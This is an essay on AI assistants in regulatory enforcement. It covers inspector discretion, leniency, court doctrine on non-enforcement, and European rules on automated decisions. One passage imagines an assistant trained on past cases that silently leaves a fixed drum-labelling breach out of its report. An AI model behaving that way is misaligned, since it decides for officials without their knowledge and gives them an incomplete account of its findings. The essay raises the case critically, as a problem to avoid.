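# How an AI assisting regulators should handle enforcement discretion and leniency

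## What is enforcement discretion, and where does AI enter it?

Enforcement discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose whether, against whom and how severely to enforce a rule. Environmental, tax and labour inspectors use it routinely. An inspector who finds boxes stacked in front of a fire exit can issue a citation, or can give a warning after watching the manager move them. A tax agency receives far more returns than it can check, so it chooses a small fraction to audit. Leniency, which makes up much of ordinary regulation, means responding less severely than the rule allows, with a warning, a reduced penalty, a waiver or no action.

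Some AI systems now rank sites or tax returns by risk, others search documents and photographs for signs of a breach, and at least one agency plans to have software draft its enforcement papers. When enforcement practice differs from the written rules, such an assistant could report every breach it detects, reproduce the regulator's existing leniency, or set out the facts and let an official choose the response. The case for each option depends on the purpose of discretion and on which of an inspector's decisions the assistant affects.

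### Four choices

In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a report to the body that advises US agencies on procedure, Karanicolas (2024) uses the term "regulatory enforcement" to cover detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws an agency administers. Officials exercise discretion at four points in this process: whom to examine, what to record as a violation, how to respond, and how much to penalise or forgive.

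Choosing whom to examine is called targeting, and tax audits are a familiar example. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes the usual arrangement. Software gives a return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official reviews that output and decides whether to pursue it. Nobody has accused the taxpayer of anything at this stage. But a return that no auditor opens draws no penalty, whatever errors it contains, so targeting probably determines more outcomes than any later choice.

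Once on site or reading the file, the inspector chooses what to record. Part of this choice is interpretation, such as deciding whether a waste container is "closed", as a rule requires, when its lid rests on the rim without its clamp. The rest is forbearance, where the inspector sees a clear breach, has someone fix it, and writes nothing down. This stage produces a finding, which states whether the evidence shows a breach of a named rule. Forbearance that produces no finding is the hardest kind of leniency to study because it leaves no record.

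How to respond to a violation is a separate question from what counts as one. *Reinforcing a "Compliance First" Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities* (Pritzlaff, 2025), a December 2025 memorandum from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), made "compliance first" the guiding principle of the agency's civil enforcement. Craig Pritzlaff was then acting head of the enforcement office. Some staff disliked the memorandum. In the E&E News article *Trump EPA preaches 'compliance first.' Does that mean enforcement last?*, one employee said the phrase sounds like "compliance only", and another had been told to pause settlement talks. A third objected to a passage on companies that question how the agency has applied the law. Staff must immediately refer such questions for a decision at national level, because inspectors and enforcement lawyers "are not responsible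 for resolving an ambiguity or concern". That passage concerns what counts as a violation as much as how to respond to one. It moves the choice from the inspector to headquarters but leaves the total amount of discretion roughly the same.

Finally, regulators decide how large a penalty to impose. In July 2025 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) widened its discounts for small employers. A 70% reduction that previously applied only to businesses with ten or fewer employees now applies to those with up to 25, according to the Department of Labor. An employer with 20 staff who qualifies for the full reduction on a $10,000 penalty pays $3,000. Jonathan Carrillo, writing for the employment-law firm Littler, adds that employers can earn a further 15% "Quick-Fix" credit by correcting a hazard within five days of its discovery. OSHA put these reductions in its field manual,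 so they are an example of a written enforcement policy, in which an agency decides once, in general terms, how lenient to be and its officers apply that decision to each case.

The four choices call for different kinds of output from an assistant. A risk score informs targeting, and a finding is a conclusion about what happened. A recommendation is a proposal for how the regulator should respond to a finding, and an enforcement decision is the legally binding choice of response. The law restricts who may make that decision, but an assistant that never makes one can still influence all four choices.

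### Why regulators have discretion

The most obvious reason for enforcement discretion is that there are never enough inspectors. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) gives an expected inspection rate of 20% per year in each state for large quantity generators, the category of facility that produces the most hazardous waste. Even in a state that meets this target, a facility can expect a visit about once in five years. Someone has to choose which facilities to visit each year, and time spent on a careful firm's paperwork leaves less time for careless firms.

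A second justification for discretion is that legislatures and agencies write rules in general terms, often with the worst operators in mind, so the rules also cover cases in which a breach does no harm. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) focuses on this problem, which it calls regulatory unreasonableness. A requirement is unreasonable at a particular site if complying with it there would bring none of the intended benefit, or would cost far more than the benefit is worth. An official is unresponsive if he or she refuses to consider a firm's argument that a requirement is unreasonable. Bardach and Kagan argue that inspectors who go by the book enforce unreasonable requirements and refuse to consider objections. They cite what is on the checklist, including things that don't matter, and may pass over a serious hazard that no rule mentions.

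Bardach and Kagan thought the worst damage came afterwards, when managers who had tried to comply and were still cited for petty violations stopped volunteering information. These managers contested what they could and did only the legal minimum. In Bardach and Kagan's view, a good inspector overlooks trivial violations in return for prompt work on dangerous ones, and reserves citations for people who abuse that bargain.

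But an inspector who is free to overlook a pointless breach is also free to overlook a friend's, as Bardach and Kagan knew well. That risk explains how the strict style came about. American reformers of the 1960s and 1970s believed that inspectors had grown too friendly with the industries they inspected, and legislators deliberately narrowed inspectors' discretion. *Going by the Book* also relies mostly on interviews and observation. It is persuasive on how legalistic inspection feels to the people inspected, but much weaker on whether flexible inspection makes workplaces safer or rivers cleaner.

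The wish to win cooperation, implicit in that idea of a trade, became a full theory in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Its best-known device is the enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the firm by explaining the rule, giving advice and asking for a correction. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then seeks a criminal one. At the top, it suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The pyramid narrows because fewer cases should end at each higher level.

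The pyramid works as a strategy in a repeated game. The regulator opens with cooperation, moves up a level when the firm responds badly, and comes back down when the firm reforms. A firm that wants to comply never faces the harsher sanctions. A calculating firm can see that each refusal makes the next response worse, so it does better by settling early. Persuasion at the base depends on the regulator being able to impose the sanctions at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed giving public-interest groups access to the same information the regulator has, to guard against the cosy relations between regulators and firms that had worried the reformers.

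All this assumes that the regulator sees the firm often enough to respond to its behaviour, and remembers what happened last time. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made this point in "Really Responsive Regulation" (2008), and also objected that some risks are too serious for regulators to start with the mildest measures and escalate gradually. If inspectors visit once every five years, a firm that ignores a warning may not face the next step until the following visit. Good records and better targeting of return visits would help, which is one argument for using software.

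Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) examines what front-line officials do rather than what they should do. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. They have too many cases, too little time, and vague or conflicting goals, and supervisors see little of their work. So they develop routines, such as rationing attention, favouring cases likely to go well, and sorting people into rough types. Lipsky argued that, for the public, these routines together are the policy. For example, a statute may set one standard for every workshop in the country, but in practice a workshop owner only has to meet the standard that local inspectors enforce.

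Lipsky's account complicates any defence of discretion. Inspectors overlook some violations for the reasons Bardach and Kagan gave, and others because the work week is nearly over or the form takes an hour to complete. Both kinds look the same in the case files that developers use to train enforcement software.

### What the software does now

EPA is the best-documented environmental example. The agency released the 2025 edition of its official *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* on February 10, 2026, and updated it that April. The inventory's definition of a use case covers any scenario in which someone designs, develops, buys or uses AI for the agency's work, so an entry may be only a plan. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), an article from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, counts 82 entries,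 including pilots and retired projects. Many of the current commercial tools do routine office work such as scheduling and comparing documents. The article concludes that practical adoption at EPA is "much more aspirational than real".

Two of the entries are especially relevant to enforcement discretion. One is a model that ranks large hazardous-waste generators for inspection and enforcement. It is the only deployed tool that EPA classes as high-impact, a federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. It was trained on past compliance records, and EPA lists its benefits as less staff time and better identification of likely violators. *EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) repeated an August 2024 list in which "Enforcement Targeting" was still a proof of concept to aid facility inspections. If that was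 the same project, it went from proof of concept to deployment in about a year and a half.

The other entry is a document reviewer for the lead-paint programme, which EPA had not yet deployed when the lawyers wrote. US rules govern how contractors do renovation and painting work that may disturb lead paint, and require landlords to disclose known lead hazards in leases. The tool would search documents, photographs and videos for descriptions of such work, and check leases for breaches of the disclosure rule. EPA also intends to have AI draft enforcement actions, on the understanding that the final determination is "inherently a government function". Officials would still make the enforcement decision, but by picking out the lease, identifying the missing disclosure and writing the draft, the software would have helped to record the violation and propose the response before any official had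 read a page.

Outsiders can't easily check how carefully EPA has thought this through. Federal policy requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact tool. In September 2026, PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a challenge to the agency's decision to withhold its final assessments as privileged internal deliberation. PEER, an advocacy group for environmental employees, has a side in the dispute, but the refusal is a matter of record.

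The IRS has gone further, at least according to its own inventory. GAO counted 126 active AI uses in that inventory as of June 2025, up from 10 in the first public list of August 2022. Some of the increase comes from older tools that were added years late, but the IRS started 84 of the 126 after June 2022. The 126 also include 77 uses that were still in development. Of the 43 uses that address tax compliance and fraud, 18 were operating. Most of them search large volumes of returns or fraud reports for anomalies or the riskiest cases, then give an official a score or recommendation.

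Any account of AI in American tax enforcement that relies on the IRS inventory will be incomplete. The IRS had marked 65 of the uses as sensitive, or as research exempt from public reporting, so the public list is much shorter than the full one. GAO also learned of several AI tools missing from the inventory that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases.

GAO reports that the IRS lost many staff in 2025. According to one official, the losses were so large that the agency may never use a model for ranking returns for audit, because there may be nobody to carry out the audits. Other officials described a slower effect, in which fewer audits produce fewer results for training and updating the agency's models. A model trained on fewer and older cases will be worse at choosing the next ones, so the shortage of inspectors that AI is often presented as a remedy for also makes the AI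 less effective.

Labour inspection offers fewer examples, at least in the United States. The Department of Labor's AI inventory lists no tool for choosing which employers to inspect. The closest it comes to casework is a tool that summarises investigation files for the office that oversees employee benefit plans, and that tool is not yet deployed. *Department of Labor AI Strategies* (Kuppa, 2025) lists a more ambitious use under consideration, a headset that an inspector would wear on site. The system would capture video and audio and generate documentation, based on citations and regulations, for a person to review. Such a device would capture leniency that currently leaves no written record. If an inspector who has always let a loose guard rail go with a word to the foreman did so again, there would be a recording of it and possibly draft documentation.

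Albania's labour inspectorate already targets inspections with software called the Matrix of Intelligence and Risk Assessment (MIRA), developed with support from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency. An article on the trade-development site eTrade for all reports more than 12,000 inspections a year, with data on over 100 variables for each. The data still reflect personal judgment, because they come from earlier inspections in which inspectors chose where to go and what to write down. The article therefore overstates the benefit when it asserts that relying on data instead of personal judgment makes decisions objective.

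Readers who look up the American documents will come across "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to make the change. The tools are the same, and EPA's *Super Intelligence* page now defines SI in the words that a 2020 statute used to define artificial intelligence.

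### A late report and an unlabelled drum

An invented case will help distinguish the options. A small metal-plating shop with a clean record files a required hazardous waste report two days late. When an inspector visits, one drum of waste has no label, and an employee labels it before the inspector leaves. The late report and the missing label are both breaches, but neither has hurt anyone. The labelling rule does have a serious purpose, because firefighters need to know what is in a drum.

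The inspector has an AI assistant that can see the filing date, the photographs from the visit and the shop's history.

- An assistant that flags would report both breaches to the inspector, the late filing and the unlabelled drum, each with its evidence and the rule it falls under.
- An assistant that mirrors would work out how the regulator has treated such breaches, from past cases or from its written policy, and would reproduce that treatment, which might mean proposing a warning or leaving the drum out altogether.
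- An assistant that defers would present the findings together with the facts that bear on leniency, such as the clean record and the immediate correction, and would leave the choice of response to the inspector.

Flagging a breach means telling an official about it. This is easy to mistake for harshness, but nothing has yet happened to the shop. The inspector who reads the flag can still close the matter with a friendly word, which is roughly the right response under the pyramid to a first, minor lapse that has already been corrected. Penalising the shop is a separate act with legal effect, and it belongs to the regulator. So a reason not to fine the plating shop over a two-day delay is not, by itself, a reason for the assistant not to mention the delay.

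Someone must read each flag, and stored flags can remain on a shop's record in the next round of targeting, so that a previously clean record now shows two entries. But omitting a flag can take a decision away from the inspector. Suppose the mirroring assistant has learned that inspectors never write up an unlabeled drum if someone labels it on the spot, so it leaves the drum out of the report. The shop is treated as leniently as it would have been anyway, but the software has chosen what to record, and the inspector doesn't know there was a violation to forgive.

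## Who may lawfully decide not to enforce, and can a machine hold that power?

In the United States, a decision to let the plating shop off would almost certainly never reach a judge. American courts readily review actions an agency takes against someone but rarely review its decisions not to act. Software could therefore take over some of these decisions without any court considering whether the law allows it.

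### Why American courts leave non-enforcement alone

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argued that the agency had approved the drugs for medical use, not for executions, and that untrained staff might fail to cause a quick and painless death. They wanted the FDA to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The commissioner refused. He wrote that the FDA's power over executions was unclear, and that even if it had that power, it could decline to use it. He added that the agency generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

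An appeals court found the refusal irrational, and the Supreme Court reversed. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies work, lets people challenge an agency's action or failure to act, except where the matter is "committed to agency discretion by law". Justice Rehnquist, writing for the Court, read that exception to cover choices for which the statute gives a judge no meaningful standard for reviewing them. He then presumed that a refusal to enforce is such a choice.

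Rehnquist's reasons were mostly practical. An agency has to judge whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows more about these questions than a court does. It "generally cannot act against each technical violation" of its statute. An agency that declines to act also uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, whereas a firm it penalises can challenge the penalty. And a decision not to enforce resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which American courts have long left to the executive.

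The presumption does not hold where Congress has told the agency how to use its enforcement powers. Rehnquist's example was a labour statute under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about an election and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. The drug statute also used "shall", stating that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but the Court treated this as standard criminal-law phrasing that does not compel the prosecution of every violator. In a footnote, the Court left open whether judges could intervene if an agency "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicated its duties. Justice Brennan, concurring, listed other cases he thought the ruling did not cover, such as non-enforcement that violates constitutional rights or results from a bribe.

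Software fits the abdication exception awkwardly. Suppose an assistant has learned from old case files to omit missing drum labels that someone fixed on the spot, and does so in ten thousand reports. The agency now has, in effect, a general policy on drum labels that nobody consciously or expressly adopted. Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result in *Chaney*, would have let courts review refusals to enforce, with deference, and would have upheld the FDA's refusal because the agency had given a sensible reason. He also observed that the majority's exceptions seem to depend on the agency explaining itself, since otherwise a judge could not tell a permissible reason from a forbidden one. When software leaves a breach out of a report, there is no explanation for a judge to review.

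The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023) also made it harder to challenge weak enforcement in court. In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to prioritise arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent unlawful entrants. Texas and Louisiana sued because two statutes say the department "shall" arrest certain other noncitizens, and the states were paying for services to people it had not detained. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the states had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because a party has no legally recognised interest in the prosecution of someone else. He added that the department lacked the resources to arrest everyone the statutes covered, and that every administration of the previous 27 years had set priorities for the same reason.

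It is uncertain how far the ruling reaches into factory or tax inspection. Kavanaugh confined it to policies on arrest and prosecution, and said the result might differ if Congress specifically authorised such suits or if the executive wholly abandoned its duties. Justice Gorsuch, who would have dismissed the case on another ground, found that limit curious because the President's discretion extends to all federal law. In *Supreme Court Limits States’ Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies*, the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to affect state challenges well beyond immigration.

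Kavanaugh added that "the question of reviewability is different from the question of legality". An agency can break the law by not enforcing it, even when nobody has the right to sue. So the absence of lawsuits would not show that an assistant may lawfully drop breaches from its reports. In *Chaney* the statute gave the discretion to a named office-holder, the Secretary of Health and Human Services. Neither case addressed whether anything other than a person could exercise it.

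### Confining, structuring and checking

If courts mostly stay out, control over leniency has to come from legislatures and from agencies themselves. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, explained how in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). Under his broad definition, an officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them free to choose between courses of action or inaction. Inaction was central to the book because outsiders seldom see decisions not to investigate or not to charge. Davis doubted that such decisions were harmless just because they favoured the person concerned. He wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", since an officer who can excuse one firm can also decline to excuse its competitor.

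Davis wanted to cut unnecessary discretion and control the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, for example with a rule that inspectors may waive a penalty for a missing label but never for a leak into a drain. Structuring it means governing how an officer chooses within those limits, through published policies, stated reasons and attention to precedent. Checking it means having a supervisor, another agency or a court review the choice afterwards.

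Since *Chaney*, American courts have done little of this checking, so more depends on the limits and the published reasons. Software could help with both by warning an inspector when a proposed waiver exceeds the limit, or by keeping a case open until the inspector enters a reason. An assistant that only learns from past cases adds none of these controls and may repeat choices that no one limited, explained or checked.

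### The duty to keep listening

Agencies can also go too far in structuring discretion. In England and other common-law countries, an official with statutory discretion may not "fetter" it by committing in advance to decide every case the same way, regardless of what anyone argues. The official may have a policy but must remain willing to consider exceptions.

The leading authority is the House of Lords' decision in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A statute allowed the Board of Trade to give grants towards new industrial plant, and the Board had a rule against paying grants on any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. It argued that the Board could not bind itself by such a rule.

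Lord Reid disagreed. He said a large authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy so precise that it could well be called a rule. He saw no objection to this, so long as the authority would still listen to "anyone with something new to say", though it need not hold an oral hearing. The Board's officials had considered everything the company put to them, and he had no doubt they would continue to.

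Although the case concerned grants, Lord Reid stated the principle for anyone who exercises a statutory discretion, so it should extend to penalties and waivers. On this reading, a regulator could adopt an exact leniency policy, for instance that a firm with a clean record pays no penalty for a report up to five days late, and could even have software apply it to each filing. But the regulator would have to remain open to exceptions. Suppose a flood closed the plating shop's office and its report arrived on the sixth day. The regulator would be shutting its ears if the system issued a penalty and the shop had nowhere to explain and no official with the power to listen.

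An inspector who has full authority to depart from the assistant's recommendations, but treats them as binding and signs whatever appears, has discretion only on paper. A high rate of agreement would not prove this by itself, since the Board of Trade also applied its £25 limit consistently and did so lawfully. A court would ask whether a good argument could have changed the outcome, and the best evidence would probably be cases in which one did.

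The rule also protects people other than the firms that officials penalise. A system that waives the penalty for every late report is as rigid as one that always imposes it. If a neighbour has evidence that the shop delayed its report to hide a spill, someone has to be able to consider that evidence.

An Australian case raised the more basic question of whether software can decide anything. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a template system, which generated a letter telling a taxpayer that a lump sum would clear a debt, including interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. The taxpayer paid the sum, and the tax office later asked for the interest. Two of the three Federal Court judges sided with the office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and that nobody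 had concluded that the office should forgive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because he thought the law has to keep up with the way automated systems are changing government decisions. Under the majority's view, a regulated firm may rely on leniency from a machine and then find that no one with authority granted it.

### Statutes that tie automation to the absence of discretion

Some European legislatures have dealt with the question directly. Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea text) allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). An administrative act is a binding ruling in an individual case, such as an order to clean up a yard.

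In German law, *Ermessen* is an authority's freedom to choose between ordering, warning and doing nothing once the legal conditions for acting are met. A *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether the facts meet a loosely worded condition, in the few areas where courts do not substitute their own view. The wording therefore rules out fully automating most choices about leniency and some findings about whether a condition is met. A separate statute governs fines for regulatory offences, but it also gives the authority discretion over whether to pursue them.

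In *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) give broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration as the main examples in practice. They also describe two situations at the edge of the prohibition where automation may be lawful. In one, the authority's internal guidelines bind its staff, so in practice officials always respond to a given breach in the same way. In the other, discretion has shrunk "to zero" because the facts leave only one lawful response. But this may not help much with enforcement, because someone usually has to look at a case to see that only one response is open, or that nothing about it calls for a departure from the guidelines.

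A decision that breaches section 35a is unlawful, but it usually stands until someone challenges it. If the case required discretion and a machine decided it anyway, the flaw is more serious and the decision may be void. The authority cannot correct the automated decision afterwards and has to start new proceedings and issue a new one.

German tax law is more permissive. Tax offices may assess a return entirely by machine unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. That reason can be an anomaly picked out by a risk-management system using confidential criteria, a random check, or an entry by the taxpayer in a special section of the return. The special section comes close to what Lord Reid wanted, because it lets a person with something unusual to say reach someone who can listen, without an official having to read every ordinary return. Bavaria went further in 2022 and dropped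 the ban on automating discretionary decisions from its own law. Instead, authorities there must regularly check their algorithms for appropriateness and objectivity, and offer advice and hearings outside the digital system.

Finland's 2023 rules address a different concern. The Finnish constitution makes each civil servant individually liable for official acts, but it was unclear which official, if any, had made an automated decision. The tax administration held the "owner" of each automated process liable. The Parliamentary Ombudsman, who oversees the legality of official conduct, considered that too indirect (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025, *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*). Agencies must now document who prepared, approved and monitors each automated procedure, and must record its rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful.

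A chapter that parliament added to the Administrative Procedure Act, which appears in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), allows an authority to settle a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. In the case of the unlabelled drum, an inspector could judge that the lapse was minor and promptly corrected, enter that judgement, and leave the system to issue the standard warning. The inspector would still have exercised the discretion in that case, even though the software completed the decision.

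Agencies can also settle questions earlier, when they write the processing rules. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office, PRH, bases its automated decisions on rules drawn from legislation or from "established decisional practice". An agency's past practice can therefore become a rule, but only after officials have examined and approved it. Mäntylä and colleagues report an objection from Finnish researchers that someone must still use discretion to decide which matters need no individual consideration. Many small choices about how to write a rule in code are also discretionary. Finnish law moves this discretion to the people who design the system and requires them to put their names to it.

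People must also write the rules for automated decisions. Finland's legislative history excludes machine learning from fully automated decisions, and the transport agency Traficom confirms that it uses no learning systems in them. Agencies can still use learning systems for support. PRH does not count a case as automated if the software only drafts the decision and an officer checks and finalises it.

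One Finnish safeguard for automated decisions is poorly suited to leniency. People who receive such a decision can normally request a correction free of charge, and a human must handle the request. The authority may omit this safeguard when it grants what a person asked for and no other party is involved. Hungary similarly limits automated decisions on applications to cases in which no party has opposing interests. This approach makes sense for a parking permit, because an applicant who gets one has no reason to appeal. A firm that escapes a penalty won't appeal either, but its neighbours and workers may bear the risk of its next breach, and they often aren't parties in the legal sense.

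### When a score counts as the decision

Section 35a and the Finnish chapter both apply to fully automated decisions, so an agency might avoid them by having an official take the final step. European data-protection law makes that harder. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered who makes the decision when one body calculates a score and another acts on it.

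SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks, could argue that it decided nothing, since the bank chose whether to lend. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses how much this depended on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The judges also saw a gap in protection if the score did not count as a decision, because the person scored would lose the right to meaningful information about how the system had produced it.

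The ruling concerned a private company, but it could be extended fairly naturally to an assistant inside a public agency. Suppose a labour inspectorate uses software that recommends a penalty for each self-employed builder who breaks a scaffolding rule, and officials confirm nearly every recommendation. A court could well treat the recommendation as the decision. The inspectorate would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and protects the people subject to them. The ruling would mostly not apply if the software recommended penalties for incorporated firms, because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies.

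Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite the criticism that the judgment replaces a clear test with a vague one. Anyone can establish whether a human took part in a decision, but it is much harder to establish how strongly that human relied on a score, and the person who has to prove it may have the least access to the records. The criticism is fair, but a signature could easily have satisfied the clear test.

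### What American agencies have to go on

American federal law has no general counterpart to section 35a. The closest thing to common guidance is *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), Recommendation 2024-5 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the advisory body for which Karanicolas wrote. Agencies are free to ignore the recommendation. Its preamble relies on an executive order that President Trump revoked about a month after ACUS adopted it, but the advice itself does not depend on that order.

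Under the recommendation, agencies should consider before using such a tool whether decision-makers can understand and explain its output, and whether the tool will "devolve decisional authority to automated systems". They should also assess the risks, check the quality of the data, and train staff to judge the output properly before relying on it. They should publish a list of the tools they meaningfully use to investigate, inspect or audit, include information about the data behind those tools, and give people an effective way to complain.

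Under the recommendation, an agency that notifies a firm of an action it has taken in an inspection, audit or prosecution should disclose whether an algorithmic tool provided a meaningful basis for that action. The plating shop should therefore learn of the software's role if software recommends fining it, but there is usually no notice when software leads an inspector to do nothing. Like *Chaney*, the recommendation leaves decisions not to act with little scrutiny, although its complaints procedure is open to people other than the regulated firm.

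Scholars disagree about whether American agencies need more law than this. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that machine learning can fit comfortably within existing doctrine. Congress may delegate power only with an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and a learning algorithm needs an even more exact goal, because someone has to specify mathematically what it should optimise. To decide what due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires, courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden of further safeguards. An algorithm that makes fewer errors than officials could fare well under that test.

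David Freeman Engstrom compares software with the way agencies actually work. He and Daniel Ho pointed out in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) that the alternative to an enforcement algorithm is often many scattered human judgements that no outsider can reconstruct. An algorithm has to encode the agency's priorities in some explicit form. That could make enforcement easier to oversee, and might even weaken the argument in *Chaney* that judges have no standard to apply.

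Danielle Citron was less hopeful in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron's main example was Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers had coded more than 900 incorrect rules. Some of these errors changed policy without the public notice and comment that a rule change would normally require. People who lost benefits could not easily find out why, because the system kept poor records of how it had reached its results. Australia's Robodebt scheme later used automated calculation to raise unlawful welfare debts on a large scale.

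Citron and Ryan Calo took the argument further in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). Legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and can respond flexibly to circumstances that no statute foresaw. Calo and Citron argue that officials weaken this justification if they pass their judgement to systems they do not understand. The warning applies with some force to enforcement discretion, which is usually defended on the ground that an experienced inspector can tell a harmless breach from a dangerous one.

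Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that no existing American doctrine flatly prohibits the use of machine learning in enforcement, but this is weak reassurance about leniency. Due process protects people when the government takes something from them, and waiving a penalty takes nothing from the firm. The people endangered by the waiver generally have no right to demand enforcement. Automated leniency fits within existing law largely because leniency of any kind gets little legal scrutiny. Coglianese and Lehr's point about exact goals is also limited, because an assistant that learns to predict what inspectors did last year has a precise mathematical goal even if nobody has decided that last year's leniency was right. Engstrom and Ho's hope is more plausible where the agency has written down its priorities before building the tool.

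### A finding, a recommendation and a decision

None of these rules prevents an assistant from making a finding. It may examine the photograph of the drum, compare it with the labelling rule and report that the evidence shows a breach. Germany has few legal barriers to such support, and Finland permits even learning systems to provide it. The legal position changes if the agency automatically attaches legal consequences to the finding, such as a higher penalty for the shop's next offence, because the finding then functions partly as a decision.

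Omitting a breach from a report is harder to justify than including it. The drug statute in *Chaney* allowed the Secretary to deal with minor violations by written notice instead of prosecution, but the Court read this as applying only after the agency was satisfied that a violation existed. An inspector who never hears about the drum cannot weigh the factors that Rehnquist thought justified leaving the choice to the agency, or keep an open mind about an exception. An agency could lawfully instruct its assistant not to report certain trivial breaches. In that case, a person with authority has made the choice in advance, as a policy that others can read and dispute.

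A recommendation is also lawful in all these systems, provided someone else really decides. That person needs the authority to depart from the recommendation and enough of the facts to see when to do so. In Europe, if officials almost always follow recommendations about individuals, those recommendations may legally count as the decisions, no matter who signs them. How often officials depart from such advice is an empirical question.

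Whether software may make the enforcement decision itself depends largely on how the legislature wrote the power. If a statute set a fixed daily charge for a late report, Germany could let software impose it, provided that a specific law allowed this. Excusing the plating shop because of its clean record is a matter of discretion, which section 35a reserves for an official. In Finland, software could issue the warning once an inspector had judged the lapse minor. It could also apply a waiver rule that officials had approved, if the rule left nothing to consider case by case. An American agency that let software make the choice would break no general statute on automation, but it would still have to show that Congress, in giving the power to a named official, allowed that official to pass it to a machine. *Chaney* makes it unlikely that anyone could bring a case to settle that question.

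## Should the assistant flag every violation?

American, German and Finnish law all allow an assistant to report the unlabelled drum to an inspector, but whether it should report every such breach is a policy question. Under complete flagging, the assistant would tell an official about every breach the evidence shows, however small and however unlikely anyone was to act on it. Governments have mostly tried harsher systems, which detect breaches in bulk and automatically send fines, debt notices or warnings. Most of the evidence on this question comes from those systems.

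### Equal treatment, deterrence and an honest count

When detection is patchy, who gets caught depends on luck and the neighbours. During the California drought of the 2010s, the city of Burbank limited lawn watering to two days a week. As West, Fairlie and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation*, a violation was detected only if a city employee or a neighbour saw it. By early summer 2015, 4.6% of households had received a notice. Then the utility ran an algorithm once over its smart-meter data, and within a week the figure had risen to about 39%. Many of the newly warned households had presumably been watering on the wrong days all along without anyone reporting them.

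Flagging every violation also makes it harder to hide the favouritism that worried Kenneth Culp Davis. If an assistant reports breaches by two competing firms, the officer can still excuse one and not the other, but a supervisor can see that this happened.

The argument from deterrence goes back to the economist Gary Becker, who proposed in 1968 that people weigh the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports that inspectors in Fresno, California, responded to only 0.4% of watering violations in summer 2016. At that rate, a $100 fine costs a violator 40 cents per violation on average. If the city caught everyone, a 40-cent fine would have the same expected cost. In principle, then, a regulator that detects every violation can punish each one much more lightly and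 still deter people equally well.

Legislators would also learn how often people break the rules they write. Meter data show that 68% of Fresno households broke the watering rule at least once in the summer of 2016. That is far more households than the city's five part-time inspectors caught, since they issued only 3,113 fines that year.

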